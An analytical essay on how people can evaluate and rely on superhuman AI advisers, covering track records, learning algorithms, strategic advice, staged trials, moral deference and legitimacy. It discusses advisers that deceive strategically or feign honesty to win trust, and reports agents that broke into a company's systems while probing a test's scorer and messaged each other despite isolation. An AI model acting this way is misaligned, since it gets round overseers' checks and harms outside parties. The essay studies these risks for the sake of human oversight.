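Goldman thought that an adviser's track record might be a novice's best evidence, and we can calculate how long a record she needs. An adviser that fails in 1% of cases has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of getting n cases right in a row, which first falls below 5% at 299 cases. So a novice who sees 299 successes without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. If one answer turns out wrong, she needs 473 cases in all for the same confidence. To be equally confident that the failure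 rate is below one in 10,000, she needs nearly 30,000 successes without a failure.

The 95% means that an adviser that fails in 1% or more of cases would produce such a record less than one time in 20. That figure can mislead someone who searches many advisers for the best record. Of 1,000 advisers that each fail in 1% of cases, about 50 will get 299 cases right in a row by luck. She should test the adviser she picks again on new cases.

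Even a long record can miss a rare harm. Meyer points out that people treated pain and fever with willow bark for thousands of years before anyone had heard of salicylic acid. They had good evidence that it worked, because patients felt better within hours. Aspirin, a close chemical relative of the bark's active ingredient, was on sale for about 80 years before doctors linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children. The danger went unnoticed through millions of successful treatments because no single family or doctor saw enough cases.

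### Learning which adviser to follow

A person who doesn't know which of her advisers is best can learn this over time with a method called multiplicative weights, or Hedge, which *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) describes. She starts by giving each adviser the same weight. For each decision, she picks an adviser at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its recommendation. Afterwards she finds out how well each adviser's recommendation would have turned out and assigns it a loss from 0 for a perfect result to 1 for the worst possible one. She then multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate she chose in advance.

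With 10 advisers and 1,000 decisions, the best value for η is about 0.136. An adviser then loses about 13% of its weight each time its recommendation is as bad as possible. An adviser that has made 50 more such mistakes than another has a weight nearly 900 times smaller, so she will hardly ever follow it.

Her regret is her total loss minus the total loss of whichever adviser turns out, in hindsight, to have been the best. *MetaCURL* (2024) restates a limit on it from a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. For N advisers and T decisions:

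regret ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8

With the best η, the right-hand side equals √((T/2) ln N). For 10 advisers and 1,000 decisions, this is √(500 × 2.303), or about 34. If the best adviser makes 50 mistakes, the person taking the advice should expect to make no more than about 84.

The proof is based on the total of all the weights. She is likely to lose when much of the weight belongs to advisers who are wrong, and in those rounds the total shrinks. But the total can't shrink below the weight of the best adviser, so her losses can't be much larger than that adviser's. The term (ln N)/η is the extra loss from learning slowly, and Tη/8 is the extra loss from overreacting to an adviser's bad luck. At the best learning rate, each term is about 17.

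The guarantee doesn't depend on why the advisers give their answers, so it holds even if some of them are incompetent or malicious. The limit on regret grows slowly as advisers are added, reaching only 83 with a million of them. She can therefore include "change nothing" as an eleventh adviser, which raises the limit by less than one and ensures that she won't do much worse than she would have done without any advice.

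However, the method needs many decisions. For a single decision with 10 advisers, the limit is 1.07, which is more than the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. She must also see what would have happened if she had followed each of the other advisers. An investor can look up the price of a share she didn't buy, but a minister who builds a bridge never finds out what a tunnel would have cost. Some versions of the method use only the results of the advice a person follows, but their guarantees are weaker.

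Losses must have a known limit too. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) gives the formula for losses of up to L instead of 1. If she adjusts the learning rate accordingly, the limit on her regret is L times as large. Suppose one decision in the thousand could cause a loss 1,000 times as large as an ordinary mistake. The limit on her regret then rises from 34 to about 34,000, which would allow the catastrophe many times over.

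### When free information cannot hurt

Free advice that a person can ignore never makes her worse off on average, provided she knows the probability of each piece of advice given each possible state of the facts. This follows from a result in Blackwell (1953), *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, which describes a source of information by those probabilities. One source is at least as good as another for every possible decision if and only if a person could imitate the second by taking the first's signals and adding noise that doesn't depend on the facts. Anyone can turn a signal into pure noise, so having a source is at least as good as having no information.

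Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a disease. Treating a sick patient brings a gain of 1 and treating a healthy one a loss of 4, so the threshold for treatment is an 80% chance of disease. Without further information, she should treat nobody. With a diagnostic system that is right 95% of the time, she treats the patients it diagnoses with the disease and gains 0.375 per patient on average. If a clerk reverses one diagnosis in ten at random, the accuracy drops to 86% and the gain to 0.15. A system that is right 70% of the time makes no difference, because its diagnosis is never enough to justify treatment.

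But if she believes the system is right 95% of the time and its answers are random guesses, she treats half of her patients and loses 0.75 per patient, which is worse than if she had not consulted it.

Someone who is unsure how reliable an adviser is can decide worse after hearing its advice, even if she has no false beliefs about its reliability. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that a related theorem by the statistician I. J. Good does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, given plausible theories of how such people should decide. For example, a doctor may know only that the system is right somewhere between 5% and 95% of the time. Suppose treatment brings a gain of 3 if the patient is sick and a loss of 1 if not. Without advice, the chance of disease is 50% and treatment is worth 1 on average. After either answer from the system, the chance could be anything from 5% to 95%. A doctor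 who prepares for the worst case then withholds treatment, whichever answer she gets, and gives up that average gain.

She could avoid this by deciding beforehand to ignore the answer. But it is disputed whether a rational person can stick to such a plan once her beliefs have changed, and the paper acknowledges that its approach to sequences of decisions may be controversial. The problem is realistic for superhuman advice because people who can't follow an adviser's reasoning will often have only a vague idea of how accurate the adviser is on a new kind of question.

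### Advisers with aims of their own

Blackwell's theorem treats the adviser's signals like thermometer readings, which don't depend on what the recipient will do with them. A strategic adviser, however, chooses its signals with the recipient's response in mind. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such an adviser can communicate when it faces no penalty for lying.

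Suppose a minister must decide what share of a budget to spend on computers, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely to be the best one. Her AI adviser knows the best share but would prefer her to spend 10 percentage points more. Each wants to minimise the square of the distance between the actual share and their own ideal. If she took the adviser's figure at face value, it would add 10 points to the best share. If she subtracted 10 points to correct for this, it would add 20. She therefore can't rely on an exact figure.

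Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, work through this case and find that the adviser can still credibly tell her whether the best share is below or above 30%, but nothing more precise. She then spends the midpoint of the range it reports, which is 15% if the share is below 30% and 65% if it is above. When the best share is exactly 30%, the adviser wants 40%, which is equally far from both. When the best share is lower, the adviser prefers 15%, and when it is higher, it prefers 65%, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

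If the adviser's bias is b, on a scale where the whole budget is 1, the boundary between the two ranges is ½ − 2b. The boundary falls as the bias grows and reaches zero at b = ¼. At that bias or above, the adviser can't credibly convey anything, and the minister does best to ignore it and spend half. A smaller bias allows more ranges, but even a bias of one percentage point allows at most seven. Making the adviser more capable would not help the minister, because it already knows the best share exactly.

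In this model the minister knows the bias and allows for it, so she never does worse than she would without advice. But if the bias is 40 points and she thinks the adviser is honest, her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 34 points, compared with 29 if she ignored the advice and spent half. A strategic adviser thus harms people who misjudge its aims, and gives less informative advice to those who judge them correctly.

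An unreliable channel can restore communication. Blume and colleagues credit Roger Myerson with the example of a carrier pigeon that gets through only half the time. The adviser sends it in one of two situations and not in the other. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows which situation she is in, but if it doesn't, she can't tell whether it got lost or never set out. An adviser may be willing to communicate this way when it would not through a reliable channel. Blume and colleagues prove that a little noise can help the minister for almost every bias below 50 points, though the gain can be small. In their example with a bias of 10 points, noise reduces the average squared error by less than 3%.

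The minister can do much better by committing herself in advance to how she will use the advice. Blume and colleagues mention work by Goltsman and others on this. A simple version is to let the adviser choose the share itself, up to a fixed maximum. For a bias of 10 points, her typical errors are:

| What the minister does | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Ignores the adviser and spends half | 29 points |
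| Listens and then decides | 18 points |
| Lets the adviser choose any share up to 90% | 9 points |

With the maximum in place, she uses everything the adviser knows and usually overspends by 10 points. If the adviser's bias were 25 points, listening to it would teach her nothing, but a maximum of 75% would still reduce her typical error from 29 points to about 20. This depends on her knowing that the adviser wants roughly what she wants, but a bit more of it. If she doesn't know its aims, she can still set a maximum to limit the damage, but she can't tell whether she will gain anything.

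### Good answers in tests

A strategic adviser that people will consult again has a reason to be honest. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Olszewski in which the adviser wants to seem honest and the decision-maker has some information of her own. If the adviser cares enough about this reputation, it reveals everything it knows.

This reason weakens as the stakes rise. Suppose the adviser gains D by lying in a real case and loses V, the value of people's future trust, by lying in a test. If a fraction q of the questions are tests and the adviser can't tell which, it gains nothing on average by lying as long as q is at least D/(D + V). For a trivial question, D is tiny, and a few tests are enough to keep the adviser honest. If D is nine times V, 90% of the questions of that kind would have to be tests.

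An honest adviser and a patient strategic one would therefore give the same answers to 299 minor questions, so a perfect record on them doesn't help people tell which they have.

Testers could give a system high-stakes questions to which they already know the answer, such as what to do with what look like the controls of a real power station. But the system might recognise the test, and nobody can stage a national reform convincingly and also know how it would have turned out. Test questions are also mostly ones that people know how to score, so even an honest adviser may do worse on questions that people can't score.

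A system may also direct its efforts at the score itself. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. A high score from such agents would not show that they would do as well at a task without a scorer. It would be much harder to detect agents that behaved well in order to gain people's trust, but the incident isn't evidence that these agents did so.

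### The drug and the reform

Suppose a machine recommends both a new drug and a new way of electing a parliament, and nobody understands its reasons for either. The two differ in what people can learn from the results:

| | Drug | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Weeks or months for most effects | Years or decades |
| Reversibility | A patient can usually stop taking it | People adapt to the new rules, and those who gain power will defend them |
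| Control group | Similar patients who take a placebo | Other countries, which differ in many ways |
| Who bears the loss | At first, volunteers who have agreed to the risk | The whole population, including opponents and children |

James Lind's 1747 test of scurvy remedies shows how much people can learn under the conditions in the middle column. He divided twelve sailors with the disease into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The pair who ate oranges and lemons improved within a week. If all the remedies had been useless and two of the men had been about to recover anyway, random assignment would have put both in the citrus pair only one time in 66. If the fruit had failed, he could have tried something else the next week. Despite this evidence, the British navy did not order lemon juice for the whole fleet until 1795.

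Testing an electoral system in the same way would take 299 elections, or 1,196 years at one election every four years. Historians could compare countries that already use different systems, but each country chose its system for reasons that also affected how well it worked.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI that covers regulatory decisions but not early discovery. Meyer worries about this gap in the regulation of drugs designed by AI. It matters less than it seems, because a clinical trial tests the molecule regardless of who or what designed it. The gap would be more serious if people relied on the designer's predictions in place of part of the trial.

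Trials can miss important harms of some drugs, while some reforms are easy to test and reverse. A trial with a few hundred patients can show that a new antibiotic cures infections, but not how quickly bacteria will become resistant once millions of people take it. Resistance develops slowly, is hard to reverse, and harms people who never took the drug. A tax office, on the other hand, can send a new reminder letter to half of its late payers, chosen at random, and go back to the old one next month. So people should look at how a particular recommendation would work in practice before they decide how much to rely on trials of it.

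Preventive advice can be the hardest to judge by results. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that trustworthy AI advisers could warn people and governments if an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly design ever more capable successors, really is dangerous, but admits that it might be too hard to confirm that such advice is wise. If governments followed the warning and no disaster happened, they still wouldn't know whether the warning had been correct. If they ignored a correct warning, they might not be able to use what they had learned.

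### Trials in stages

Although nobody can test a national reform 299 times, a country can often introduce it in steps. Suppose a minister thinks a reform is 90% likely to be good, with a gain of 1 if it is good and a loss of 99 if it is bad. She should not introduce it everywhere at once, because 90% is below the threshold and the expected result is a loss of 9. If she first tries it on 1% of the population and extends it only after the trial shows that it is good, the loss from a bad reform falls to 0.99 and the expected result is a gain of about 0.8. The trial is worth running as long as the reform is at least about 50% likely to be good.

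A trial lowers the threshold because the minister can stop the reform if it goes badly. The small scale alone would not lower it. The gain and the loss in the trial region shrink in proportion, so the threshold would still be 99% if nobody learned anything from the trial. If one in ten bad reforms passed the trial, the minister would need to be about 92% sure before she started.

Doctors face a similar choice when they can order another test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between. Testing is not always best because tests carry risks. For a reform, the main drawback of a trial may be delay, which is serious if the present institutions are failing.

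Larger stages reveal rarer harms. A harm that affects one person in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 people, but is almost certain to appear among 10,000. If the minister enlarges the trial in steps, she is likely to discover common harms before many people are exposed to them.

The result of a trial in one region can still fail to hold for a whole country. If one town cuts its business tax, its revenue may rise because firms move there from neighbouring towns, but firms have no reason to move if every town makes the same cut. A trial may also end before slow effects appear. A strategic adviser could exploit both weaknesses by recommending reforms that look good on a small scale or for a short time. The chance of a bad reform passing its trial would then be much higher than one in ten, and as that chance approaches certainty, the threshold returns to 99%.

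The minister also needs to keep the reform reversible. A parliament can repeal a law, but it can't easily bring back officials who have retired or restore skills that nobody has practised for ten years. If a machine takes over planning a power grid, the change can be reversed only while engineers can still plan the grid themselves. The minister should therefore pay to maintain the old system during the trial. She should also announce beforehand which results would count as failure and who has the power to end the trial, because people who benefit from the reform will have reasons to reinterpret poor results.

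### Advisers that share an error

When a trial is impossible, people may ask several advisers instead. If three advisers like those in the earlier example, each right 95% of the time, make independent errors and all agree, the probability that they are right is about 99.99%. That would be high enough to justify following their advice even if the possible loss were 99 times the possible gain.

But suppose the advisers are all wrong together on 1% of questions and their other errors are independent. Three advisers who agree are then right only 98.9% of the time. Asking more advisers doesn't help, and no number of them would reach 99%. To know whether she has met the threshold, the minister therefore needs to know how often the advisers are all wrong together. This is hard to measure because such failures are rare and produce no disagreement.

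Multiplicative weights doesn't protect against shared errors either. It guarantees only that a person does almost as well as her best adviser. If all ten advisers recommend the same harmful policy 100 times, her regret is zero even though she has suffered the harm 100 times. Including "change nothing" among the advisers helps only if she notices the harm, but it gives her an option that doesn't share the machines' errors.

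Goldhaber wants AI advisers to have "shared epistemics", a common foundation that lets people and machines trust each other's reasoning. This could help rival governments agree on what to do. It would also make their advisers' agreement weaker evidence, since a fault in the common foundation could mislead all of them. Governments could get both easier agreement and independent evidence by having some advisers that work together and others that different teams build separately, with different data and methods. Debate is another way to use a second adviser, as long as the two don't share the same error.

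Advisers who are consulted separately also have to be kept from communicating with each other. METR found that the approximately 1,200 agents in the July test had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. Anyone who had counted their answers as independent opinions would have badly misjudged the strength of the evidence.

A trial can reveal the advisers' errors because whether patients recover or die doesn't depend on what the advisers believe. It is less likely to do so if the same advisers choose what it measures. If they think only income matters, they may recommend a reform that raises incomes but damages family life, and then design a trial that records only incomes. The reform would pass the trial, and more trials of the same kind would make people more confident in it.

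## Advice about values and about outcomes we cannot picture

A minister who knows that family life matters can correct a trial that records only incomes. In some decisions, though, nobody is sure what should count as success. People may disagree about what is right, not know how much they would value an outcome, or lack the concepts to describe it. If they let an adviser settle these questions too, they depend on it for the standard they would use to judge its advice.

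### Taking moral views on another's word

If legislators had good reason to trust a machine's list of the animals that feel pain, few philosophers would object to their believing it. But many would be uneasy if the legislators also relied on the machine alone to conclude that eating those animals is wrong.

In Pierson and Gibert's podcast interview *Sarah McGrath*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath compares two husbands. One turns left because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, tells him to. The other sees nothing wrong with eating meat but became a vegetarian because his wife told him it was immoral. The second seems odd in a way the first does not. McGrath calls his case pure moral deference, because he has all the facts his wife has and relies on her only for moral judgement. A student who believes a history professor about which Nazi was the worst is deferring impurely, because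 the professor knows more about what each did.

A lot of moral advice from machines would be impure in this sense. A machine might predict better than anyone how a law would affect poor families, and legislators could take its forecast and make the moral judgement themselves. Their deference would be pure if they knew the consequences and still relied on the machine to judge whether the law is just.

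In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) attributes the unease to the deferring person's lack of moral understanding. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can infer from the reason that the action is wrong, and find the reason when told that the action is wrong. She can also do both in similar cases that she hasn't met before. These abilities amount to comprehension applied to morality. Hills compares them to swimming, which people learn by practice and can't acquire by being told.

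Hills values moral understanding both because it helps people judge new cases correctly and because actions can lack moral worth without it. Immanuel Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He means well, but Hills says his action lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to what makes it right. She allows exceptions for children and for adults with badly biased judgement. A poor judge of moral questions may do better to follow instructions, just as a person who can't stop after one glass of wine shouldn't imitate someone who can.

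McGrath (2023) agrees that people who defer on moral questions usually can't act for the reasons that make an action right. They also can't defend their views when others ask for reasons, which people generally do when they hear a moral claim. But she thinks deference can still give them moral knowledge, and that most people first acquire it by adopting the beliefs of those around them.

Others see nothing wrong with moral deference as such. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a couple who wonder whether it is fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They want the money, so they don't trust their own judgement and ask a friend. If they kept thinking after she answered, they might only talk themselves out of good advice. Some people are also better at telling teasing from bullying, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

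Sliwa thinks the examples that make deference look bad involve problems other than deference. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. It is disturbing that he needs to ask, but once he does, he should listen to the answer. The question of whether to eat meat is different. Reasonable people disagree about it, so a friend's opinion can't settle it, just as one expert's opinion can't settle whether a disputed painting is by Monet.

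David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this can require them to defer to a moral expert. Suppose a legislator is wrong about one moral question in five and her adviser about one in twenty. If she insists on her own judgement, she will make four times as many mistakes, and other people or animals will suffer most of the harm. Acting on reasons she understands does not seem important enough to justify that harm.

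In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa also objects that Hills's list of the abilities involved in moral understanding leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If she is right, someone who has lived through humiliation may understand what is wrong with it better than someone who explains it well. A fluent explanation from a machine would then be a poor substitute for experience, and a person who couldn't answer the machine's arguments might still be right to resist them.

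The defenders of deference have a good case where people can recognise a moral expert, but McGrath doubts that people usually can. A driver who follows his wife's directions finds out whether they were right when he arrives, but no later event will show everyone whether eating meat was wrong. People therefore tend to credit someone with good moral judgement when she agrees with them.

Judging an adviser by how often it agrees with us can go wrong. Suppose a woman is right about 80% of yes-or-no moral questions. A perfect adviser would agree with her on 80% of them. An adviser that was right 60% of the time, with errors independent of hers, would agree with her on 56%. So agreement is some evidence of good judgement. But an adviser that repeated her opinions would agree with her every time and be right only 80% of the time. If she chose the adviser that agreed with her most, she would prefer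 this flatterer to the perfect adviser. She can't avoid the problem by looking for 80% agreement, because she doesn't know how often she is right.

McGrath thinks experience can count for or against a moral belief. For example, a woman might become less sure that something is wrong when she learns that a neighbour she admires does it. But McGrath points out that decent people often take part in a serious wrong that their society doesn't recognise. Most eighteenth-century slave owners would have concluded that an adviser who condemned slavery had poor judgement.

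An adviser could instead point out considerations that people had overlooked and let them decide. Hills accepts this kind of advice because the listener still uses her own moral understanding. This would probably be the best use of a superhuman moral adviser for as long as people could understand the considerations it raised. Once they couldn't, they could only defer to the adviser, with little evidence that it was right.

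### When a person's own values don't settle the choice

People can also be unsure what is good for them. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) argues that if a person's values don't already determine the rational choice, AI won't determine it either. He assumes that the AI draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist and that its users know roughly how accurate it is. He defines the rational choice as the option with the highest expected value, meaning the one worth most on average.

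Some choices are hard even when people know the outcomes. For example, a student might have to choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were equal, an extra £100 a year for doctors would make medicine the better choice, and it doesn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

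Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can either drift into one or commit to it. By committing, she gives herself a new reason to choose it, such as wanting to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's health. Villiger thinks talking with an AI system can help her commit, since she may find a reason in its text and make it her own. But if she asks the system which career to choose and obeys, she hasn't committed to anything and could just as well have chosen at random.

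An adviser that learns from people's behaviour may miss that they had a choice to make. A man who commits to tennis over football will choose tennis every weekend, as if he had always preferred it. Villiger warns that a system may therefore present one option as better when people were free to commit to either.

The same could happen when a country chooses how to elect its parliament. Proportional voting gives parties seats in line with their votes, while single-member districts more often produce one governing party that voters can blame. If the two systems were on a par for some country, no forecast would show which to adopt. The country would have to decide what sort of democracy it wanted to be, and AI advice that presented one system as the correct answer would hide that decision.

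Another difficulty is that people sometimes can't know what an outcome would be like. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it and it may also change what they value. Paul's best-known example is becoming a parent. A woman who enjoys parties can't know beforehand what it will be like to love her own child, and afterwards she may no longer care about parties. Paul concludes that the woman can't choose rationally in the usual way, whichever option she picks.

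Villiger gives several reasons to doubt that a machine with data on millions of parents would help. If a mother rates parenthood at 70 on her own scale of value, someone else can't interpret the number unless they can match two points on their scales. People can convert Fahrenheit to Celsius because they know where water freezes and boils on both, but Villiger thinks no such fixed points exist for values. People can use ratings such as "liked" and "extremely liked" instead, though they may not mean the same things by them.

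Villiger also considers a proposed system that would predict the wishes of patients who can't speak for themselves, using their emails and social media posts as well as data about similar people. He argues that when the choice is transformative, there is a problem with either way of making the prediction. A prediction based on people who have had the experience reflects their values rather than the patient's, while one based on what the patient has liked in the past isn't about the new experience.

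The dilemma is less serious than Villiger suggests. A diner who has never eaten shellfish can estimate her risk of an allergic reaction only from other people's reactions, and Villiger treats that as an ordinary rational choice. Likewise, an accurate forecast of how much she will value parenthood is a forecast of her own values, even if the data came from strangers. The missing fixed points are a problem, though perhaps not a fatal one. Health economists compare illnesses by setting death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone. This is only roughly fair, since people don't all value health equally, but a rough comparison may be enough when one option is much better than the other.

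Villiger goes on to grant, for the sake of argument, that the forecasts are accurate. He replies that the woman would still have to decide how much weight to give her present values and how much to give those she would have as a parent. But she may not need an exact answer. Suppose a life without children is worth 6 to her by either set of values, while parenthood is worth 4 by her present values and 10 by a parent's. If she gives the later values a weight of w, and her present ones the rest, parenthood is the better choice when:

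4(1 − w) + 10w > 6, or w > 1/3

If she is sure that her future values deserve at least as much weight as her present ones, she should have the child. She couldn't have known this without the forecasts, so the machine made a rational choice possible. The example assumes that both sets of values fit on one scale, which brings back the problem of fixed points. Still, it shows that Villiger's conclusion is too strong, because advice can settle some transformative choices, though not all.

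He says that AI can't determine the right weight because that is a normative question, one about what people ought to do. This follows only if an adviser can't know the answers to such questions better than people do, and Enoch's defence of deference allows that an adviser can. Someone who accepted that defence could ask a wise enough machine for the weight, though she would face the difficulty McGrath describes in telling whether it was wise.

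### Advice that changes what people want

An adviser can also make its forecasts come true by changing people's tastes. Villiger cites a warning by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin about systems that recommend films. If a viewer only moderately enjoys a film, the system can correct its prediction or keep recommending similar films until he likes them. Either way, its measured accuracy goes up. Psychologists have found that people often come to prefer things they encounter repeatedly.

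Reforms can work in the same way, which makes trials of them harder to interpret. Suppose 40% of a region's people favour a reform before it starts and 80% do ten years later. They may have learned that it was good, or the reform may have changed what they value. A strategic adviser could recommend exactly the reforms that lead people to approve of them.

The two explanations can be hard to distinguish, as New Zealand's change of voting system shows. About 54% of voters chose a new, more proportional system in 1993, and about 58% voted to keep it in 2011, after it had been in use since 1996. The 2011 result is good evidence that the system hadn't disappointed most people, but it doesn't show whether they would have been equally content with the old one, or how much of their support came from habit.

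### What one would want if one understood

Parents can tell a childless friend something about their lives, but a superhuman adviser might recommend a way of life that nobody could describe in human concepts. If human minds could not grasp the concepts needed to describe it, no explanation would help. Someone might then adopt the rule "I will choose whatever I would want if I understood".

Philosophers have used a similar idea to define what is good for a person. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what that person would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information and reasoned without error. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead.

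The informed Lonnie is an adviser and need not want for himself what he recommends. A wine expert who dislikes cheap wine can still see that a friend with untrained taste would enjoy it and recommend it to her. Railton's theory can therefore allow for some differences between the person choosing and the ideal adviser.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single point of view could take in all the lives a person might lead. To compare them properly, the ideal adviser would have to know what it is like to live each one. If it lived them one after another, the earlier lives would affect how it experienced the later ones. Someone who remembers a career in a big city, for example, can't experience village life as a villager who has never left home does. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But Sobel doubted that anyone could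 then judge the lives fairly, since a person's reaction to a memory depends on what else she remembers.

He also worries that such an adviser might see the ordinary life of the person it advises as she would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. This could happen even if the adviser was once her or began with her values.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. To take in so much information, a person might need a different temperament and different abilities, and the experience would change what she cared about. Rosati asks why this altered person's wishes should have any authority over the original person. An ideal adviser who no longer shares the original person's concerns is, for that person's purposes, hardly different from a well-informed stranger.

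These objections don't affect Lonnie much. He needs to learn only one fact, and he already wants to feel better, so he will recognise good advice by its results. The objections become stronger the more the informed self differs from the person who must choose. They are strongest for outcomes beyond human concepts, where she most needs the rule's help and gets the least, because a mind that could understand those outcomes might have little in common with hers.

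Even if a theory of ideal advisers were correct, she couldn't consult her informed self. The machine would have to report what that self would want, and it could describe almost any recommendation in those terms. She might ask it to teach her gradually, and to stop if she came to dislike where the lessons were leading. But each lesson could change how she judged the next. After a hundred small steps, each acceptable to her at the time, she might want something that would have horrified her at the start.

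She can still judge the parts of the outcome she can describe. For example, she could refuse any proposal that would kill people, cause them severe pain or prevent them from leaving. If the machine admits that its proposal would do one of these things, she can reject it without understanding the rest, although she may sometimes miss something wonderful. If the proposal passes, she knows only that it avoids these harms. For anything beyond that, she has to trust the adviser much as Huuhtanen's dog trusts its owner at the vet's. The risk is smaller if she can go back, as long as she would still want to.

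### Deciding for people who cannot assess the reasons

A person may take such a risk with her own life, but a reform also binds people who voted against it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that rule by opaque systems threatens the legitimacy of government even if the systems make good decisions. Public decisions can force people to act against their will, so people are entitled to a fair procedure. Danaher holds that they must be able to take part in it and understand how it works. As governments rely more on systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, citizens lose the ability to assess the reasons for the rules they live under. Letting people interfere also becomes harder to justify as the systems perform better.

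Danaher builds on David Estlund's argument against rule by the wise. Estlund grants that some people may know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them the right to rule, because reasonable citizens could reject any proposed way of picking them out. Danaher applies the same objection to machines. He considers several remedies, including human review of the systems' decisions, but doubts that they would remove the threat.

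One reply is that people already live under expert decisions they don't understand. Few citizens could explain why a central bank raised interest rates by a quarter of a point or why a regulator refused to approve a drug. They accept these decisions partly because they can challenge officials in court, complain to their representatives and vote out the government responsible. On this view, citizens need the power to contest decisions and remove the people who make them, and they can have that power without understanding the decisions.

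No modern state would meet Danaher's condition if it required every citizen to understand every decision. But the comparison with central banks is limited, because other economists can point out a central bank's mistakes, and citizens who don't follow the argument still learn that there is one. Similarly, a woman who appeals against the loss of a disability payment needs to know what the decision was based on to show that it was wrong, and not only that it hurt her. If no human expert can follow the system's reasoning, citizens will need rival machines to find grounds for complaint, and some way to judge between the machines.

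Removing those responsible also becomes harder. Voters can dismiss a minister who followed bad advice, but her successor may depend on the same adviser. Citizens have real power over the adviser only if they can replace it with another or with people who still know how to do the work.

Officials could give citizens reasons for relying on a system, even if they couldn't explain its reasoning. Dina Babushkina argues that anyone who uses AI to make a decision is obliged to evaluate the reasons for acting on its output. She imagines someone who must decide whether to adopt an unseen animal and has only a program's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. The program has a high success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs. The person can't be expected to read the program's code but can ask how its makers tested it and whether the animal's photograph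 is like the ones in the test.

A minister could answer similar questions about a reform. She might tell citizens that two regions had tried it, that corruption had fallen in both, and that independent teams had looked for harms. People could examine and dispute these claims, so the decision would rest on public reasons even if the adviser's reasoning were opaque. This partly answers Danaher, but only where such evidence exists and people agree that less corruption is worth the reform's drawbacks.

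The proposal to change how a country elects its parliament is especially difficult, because elections are the main way citizens remove those responsible for a mistake. If the new rules favoured the party that introduced them, voters might be unable to undo the mistake by voting. Parliament could reduce this danger by making the reform lapse after two elections unless it is renewed by a referendum in which every vote counts equally. Citizens could then reject the reform without understanding why the machine had recommended it. Some would have come to like it through habit, so voters should also hear from people who had lived under both systems.

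A referendum would give people less protection against a change in who may own land. By the time they voted, new owners would have built houses and former owners might have moved away or died. Citizens would therefore need better reasons before the reform began, when they had the least evidence about its effects.

Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, has proposed that citizens choose a society's aims and leave experts to find the means. Under this arrangement, the machine would forecast the results of different reforms rather than recommend one. For instance, it might forecast that one set of land rules would raise average incomes by 8% but empty a third of the villages, while another would raise them by 3% and keep most villages inhabited. Citizens could choose between these outcomes without following the calculations, though they would have to rely on the forecasts. If the two outcomes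 were on a par, citizens could commit themselves to one by voting.

This arrangement fails when citizens can't describe the outcomes. If the machine recommended institutions whose benefits nobody could express in human concepts, a majority might still vote to adopt them. Those voters would be deciding whether to trust the machine, since they wouldn't know what they were choosing. They could give the minority evidence of the machine's past success, but they couldn't explain what the new institutions were supposed to achieve.
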